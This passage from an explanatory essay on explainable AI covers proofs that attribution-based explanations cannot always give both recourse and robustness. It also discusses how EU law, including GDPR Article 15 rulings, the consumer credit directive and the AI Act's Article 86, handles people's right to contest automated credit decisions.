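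*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can. The result for groups does not address the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns a different failure.

### Why recourse can conflict with robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no method can give useful advice to everyone who could benefit from it and also guarantee that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice, which seems a reasonable requirement.

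An explanation can be treated as a list of numbers that gives a direction in which to change the features. It provides recourse if the person can get the outcome she wants by moving in that direction, by an amount within her means. It is robust if it changes continuously as the input changes.

One example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch rail card. Suppose an automatic check accepts a picture only if the background is at least 100 units lighter or darker than the person, and a user can change the background by up to 150 units. If the background is 60 units lighter than the person, the user must lighten it further, because darkening it by 150 would leave it only 90 units darker. For the same reason, the user must darken a background that is 60 units darker. If the difference is 50 units or less, either direction works.

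The explanation must therefore be negative, meaning "darken", at −60 and positive at +60. If it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, it would not tell a person which way to change his picture, even though he could easily fix it.

The theorem applies to any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that people can change their inputs enough and are not already satisfied. For each such measure, some continuous model causes the conflict. The theorem does not establish how often the conflict affects people, but the conflict does not require an unusual model. The researchers expect it in decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with an added squared term.

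SmoothGrad is robust but does not always provide recourse. For the function x², it returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0 even though moving either way would increase the output. A counterfactual always provides recourse when recourse is possible, but a small change in the input can reverse its advice. If a user's background is one unit lighter than he is, the advice is to lighten it by 99 units, but if it is one unit darker, the advice is to darken it by 99. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority, which is sensible because both pieces of advice work.

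There is no conflict if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves smoothly as the person's input changes. The salary and balance rule meets this condition because it gives the loan to everyone at or above a straight line. The nearest counterfactual is therefore robust, but that does not make it good advice, because salary and savings are still linked.

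Another solution is to give people several options. The user of the photograph check could learn that either lightening or darkening the background would work, and the list of options could change gradually from one picture to the next.

### Whether a person can contest a decision

Someone who thinks a decision was wrong may want to overturn it rather than change her own circumstances. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article by SmarterArticles, describes a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that assessment.

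On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every calculation would not be enough. The Court based its ruling on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and tied the explanation to her ability to challenge the decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

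The Court suggested that a company could explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and supports only a claim about the model's output. CK could learn that a higher income would have changed the assessment without learning how to earn more. But if the company had recorded her income wrongly, that information could help her contest the decision.

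Other EU laws add similar rights. From 20 November 2026, a revised consumer credit directive will let people ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and a review by a human. These rights apply even if the assessment is only partly automated, while the GDPR right generally concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court interpreted the GDPR's condition broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

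Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly harms their health, safety or rights. These systems include many used in hiring and lending. The explanation covers the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 still appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a separate chapter. Because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, people may have difficulty using it before the postponed rules apply.

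In 2026, researchers questioned whether technical explanations can fulfil these rights. According to SmarterArticles, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found in a systematic review that most literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

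The salary and balance rule shows how a correct explanation can fail to reveal an error. Suppose the lender's policy is to approve anyone who scores at least 200,000, but a programmer typed 225,000, so the applicant with exactly 200,000 points was wrongly refused. If average applicants earn $90,000 and have $29,000 in the bank, her Shapley values are −15,000 for salary and −20,000 for balance. These values would be the same with either threshold, because the threshold does not affect the score. A counterfactual would correctly show that she needs 25,000 more points, but she would not notice the error unless she knew the policy.

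To call a decision wrong, someone needs a standard outside the model, such as the lender's policy, an accurate record or the law. If the complaint is that the applicant would have repaid, the evidence may never exist, because the lender did not give her the loan.

An explanation can still be grounds for a review even if it doesn't prove an error. If the lender recorded her salary as $57,000 instead of $75,000, she could spot the mistake in a list of the data it used without needing an attribution, though one might help her decide which entries to check first. If an explanation attributed the decision partly to her sex, she could ask for an investigation, but the model might be using that feature to correct for bias in another, as in the hiring example from the section on suppressor variables.
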